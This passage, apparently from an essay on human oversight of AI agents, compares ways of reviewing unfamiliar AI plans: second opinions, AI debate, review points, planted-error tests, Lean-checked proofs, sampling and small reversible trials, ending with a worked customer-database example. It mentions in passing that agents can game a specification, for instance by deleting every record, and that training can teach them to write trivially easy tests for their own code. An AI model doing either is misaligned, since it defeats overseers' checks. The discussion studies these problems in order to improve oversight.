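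Letting reviewers adjust a plan therefore makes them less likely to reject a good one, but their changes can damage it. Dietvorst and colleagues always offered a model that was better than most participants, so they did not test whether letting people adjust advice slightly also makes them accept bad advice. Their forecasts were also separate from one another, whereas changing one aircraft's heading or one half of a sepsis treatment can invalidate the reasons for the rest of the plan. A reviewer who edits a plan should have the whole plan checked again.

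### Second opinions

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's recommendation. In two experiments with 944 participants, some also saw a second opinion on every review. Those who did followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the opinion to a person or another AI.

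In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the main experiments because it compares people who chose to ask with similar people who couldn't.

The effect of a second opinion on approvals also depends on how an organisation combines the two judgements. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, a reviewer rejected every plan she found strange, including 60 of the 100 unsound plans and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Suppose a colleague finds the same proportion of each kind strange, and that the two reviewers' reactions are independent within each kind.

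| Rule | Unsound plans stopped | Sound plans rejected | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 | 180 | 560 |
| Reject if either finds it strange | 84 | 324 | 512 |
| Reject only if both find it strange | 36 | 36 | 608 |

Requiring both reviewers to object before a plan is blocked works best here because it saves many sound plans. If an unsound plan did 20 times as much harm as a sound one did good, instead of 4 times, letting either reviewer block a plan would work best. But two people with the same training may find the same plans strange. If their reactions match exactly, both rules give 560 and the second reviewer adds nothing. Someone who knows the unfamiliar method would be a better second reviewer than another colleague who does not.

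### AI critics and debate

A second AI system can look for flaws in a plan. This could reduce mistaken approvals, but a persuasive critic could also talk a reviewer out of a sound plan. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that found flaws in AI output better than individual people did. People working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an obscure scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general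 beliefs about the topic.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When participants questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. An AI that explains why its own plan is good is more like this single advocate than a debate. Still, participants who read a debate were wrong about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

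Combining several people's votes after a debate produced the best results. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent beforehand and 62.2 per cent afterwards. An organisation that wants several opinions on a plan may do better to collect them separately than to hold a meeting.

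Debate also seems to make people less likely to abandon a correct answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, 8.6 per cent switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9 per cent after hearing from a single AI advocate.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, fact-checking raters who saw a debate were no more accurate than unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong, and may have ignored the arguments. Weaker AI models were also unreliable judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. A weaker model is therefore a poor substitute for a human reviewer as the judge of a debate.

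These experiments used claims with known answers, but they are relevant to unfamiliar plans because many of the judges began with a belief that made the correct answer seem less likely. When a reviewer is judging a plan, one AI could argue for the unfamiliar method and another for the reviewer's usual one. This would give her a comparison of the two methods, which most explanations leave out.

### Fewer and larger review points

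Asking for approval less often should reduce wrongful approvals caused by fatigue, but an error can then spread further before anyone sees it. If an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of 30, a user who checks only at the end finds 27 later steps built on it, while a user who checks every ten steps finds seven.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places review points where they minimise the expected time for checking, finding errors and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut task time by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. The comparison does not show whether people caught more errors than they would have by approving every step.

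A review point that covers more steps also lets the reviewer see related steps together, such as when an agent copies customer records to a folder and later makes them public. She still needs help connecting them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval prompts, reviewers of 12-step tasks approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests when they had a full log, and 13 of 60 when the prompt also stated the combined effect. But when the violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 whether or not the prompt stated the combined effect.

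Software can state the combined effect only if it detects it. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately and found that it detected 89 per cent of violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, one agent's rate of completed unsafe actions fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. A reviewer who relied on the monitor could miss the violations it didn't detect, because nothing on the screen would point to them.

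Reviewing more steps at once can also increase wrongful rejections, because a reviewer may reject sixteen steps over an objection to one. She would lose less of the plan if she could send back that step and ask the agent to revise the others to fit.

### Planted errors with feedback

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands measured how often reviewers missed them. An employer could run such tests routinely and tell each reviewer afterwards what she missed. This should reduce wrongful approvals, since she would encounter errors more often and have a reason to check even when real ones are rare. It may also make her suspicious of everything, so the employer should also record how often she rejects sound plans.

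In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos without help, then scored them again with an AI's ratings visible. The researchers had shifted some of those ratings by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not say that they had planted errors. Because they left other ratings unchanged, they could count false alarms as well as the planted errors the experts caught.

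The same technique could directly measure how often reviewers wrongly reject sound plans. An employer could plant sound plans that use unfamiliar methods alongside unsound plans that look ordinary. A reviewer who had only learned to reject whatever looked odd would tend to reject the sound plans and approve the unsound ones.

No published trial appears to have tested whether feedback on planted errors improves people's later approvals. Individual results would also be imprecise. If a reviewer stops 16 of 20 plans with planted errors, her true rate of stopping such plans could plausibly be between 58 and 92 per cent. An employer should therefore be slow to judge one person on a few tests, though it could combine results across a team.

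### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes approve a result without understanding how anyone found it. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that any method needs about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The refutation showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than n. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the same month.

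According to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's refutation came with a proof that a computer had checked in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Because the Lean check had already settled whether the result was correct, they could go straight to understanding it.

In Lean, for example, one can prove that the square of every odd number is odd by writing the number as 2k + 1 and showing that its square equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which has the same form. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step does not. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how strange the approach seems, so a reviewer has no reason to reject a proven result because of its method.

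A reviewer who uses a proof checker such as Lean can still approve the wrong statement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published result was narrower than the announcement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but the reviewer has to read that statement and decide whether it is the one she cares about.

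### Why few plans have an exact specification

A proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the plan must achieve. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to merge duplicate customer records and specifies that no two records may share an email address. The agent could satisfy this by deleting every record. If she adds that every original email address must still appear, the agent could discard all the phone numbers. If she also requires it to keep every phone number, the agent could attach one customer's number to another's record. Each added requirement rules out one bad plan she has thought of.

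She would have to specify what else must not happen while the agent works, such as copying the records to a public folder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions and failures in advance.

Even an exact specification may depend on facts that a proof cannot establish. A controller can require two aircraft to stay 5 nautical miles apart, and software could prove that a given turn achieves this for certain positions, speeds and winds. If one aircraft reports the wrong position, the proof is still valid, but the aircraft may come too close. In sepsis treatment, doctors want the patient to recover, and definitions alone cannot determine how her body will respond to a drug.

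Some parts of a plan may still be provable. The programmer could get a proof that the merge loses no phone numbers, then use other methods to check whether it joins the right people.

### Independent tests of the result

If a plan produces many separate results, a reviewer can check a random sample of them. If 1 per cent of an agent's merged records are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A reviewer who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, however unfamiliar the method was.

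Testing a plan on a small sample can reduce both unwarranted resistance and rubber-stamping, because it gives reviewers evidence about the result instead of an impression of the method. It is less likely to catch rare but serious failures. A plan that ruins one record in 10,000 will almost always pass, even if that record belongs to the company's largest customer.

The tests also have to be independent of the system that produced the plan, since training can teach an agent to write trivially easy tests for its own programs. A reviewer's own tests can also miss a flaw if the reviewer misreads the results. Some of the programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied misread evidence of a defect. Before running a test, it helps to write down which result would lead to a rejection.

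### Small reversible trials

A reviewer can also try a plan on a small scale and undo it if it fails. With the old planner, a strange plan had a 0.75 chance of being sound and the threshold was 0.8, so she rejected it and gained nothing. Suppose a cheap trial exposes 80 per cent of unsound plans and every sound plan passes. The chance that a plan is sound once it has passed is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

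That is above the threshold, so she should approve it. Each strange plan is now worth 0.75 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.55 on average, not counting the resources the trial uses. Across the 240 strange plans, this raises the total value by 132, from 560 to 692.

A small, reversible trial can let a bad plan through if the harm appears only at full scale. It can also lead reviewers to reject a good plan if the benefit comes late. For example, a ten-move trial of AlphaGo's move 37 would have shown little. Some actions, such as sending an email or giving a drug, cannot be undone, although a doctor can sometimes start with a low dose. No published experiment appears to have measured how such trials affect people's approval decisions, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning.

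### Learning the unfamiliar method

Reviewers can also learn an unfamiliar method until it is familiar. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans of several moves. They kept the patterns that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples.

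The researchers then gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row, as the start of a plan to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four became better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments also suggested they understood and appreciated its plans.

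This is good evidence that a strange method can become familiar to an expert, but the study was small and compared the players only with their own earlier results, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also chose only teachable concepts, so other parts of AlphaZero's play may remain strange however long people study them.

Learning a method should reduce wrongful rejections, but it can also make people too generous. After move 37 succeeded, observers gave AlphaGo's weaker move 48 the benefit of the doubt. The grandmasters learned from positions in which AlphaZero's choice was treated as the right answer. A reviewer would also need examples in which the same method failed, to learn to tell good uses from bad ones.

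### A customer database from plan to approval

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to merge duplicates in a database of 50,000 customers. Before reading the agent's plan, she writes down that she would match records by email address and expects about 2,000 duplicates. She does not show her notes to the agent.

The agent proposes merging 3,100 pairs of records. It used a neural network to turn each record into a list of numbers, then selected pairs whose lists are similar. The reviewer has never seen this done. The proposal includes the 2,000 pairs she expected and 1,100 pairs with different email addresses, so she concentrates on the 1,100. The agent reports 95 per cent confidence, but she learns that its developer measured this on records with matching addresses, so she disregards the figure for the other pairs.

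She asks a second AI to argue against the plan. It warns that the agent may merge parents with children who have the same name and address. She then checks a random sample of 300 of the 1,100 pairs, viewing the two records in each pair side by side without the agent's verdicts. Six pairs are wrong, and each is a parent and child. That is 2 per cent of the sample, which suggests about 22 wrong merges among the 1,100.

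Rejecting the plan would lose more than a thousand correct merges. Instead, she adds a rule that the agent must never merge people with different dates of birth, and has it redo the whole plan. It now proposes 1,050 merges beyond those she expected. She checks a new random sample of 300 of these and finds no errors, so probably fewer than ten of the 1,050 are wrong. A separate program confirms that the plan keeps every phone number and email address and that no data leaves the working folder.

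She makes a backup and lets the agent merge 100 pairs in the live database. The sales team uses the records for a week and reports no problems, so she approves the rest. She has approved the revised plan, the trial and the full run instead of dozens of commands. She still does not know why the network gives two records similar numbers, but she has good evidence that the merges are right and can restore the old records if they are not.
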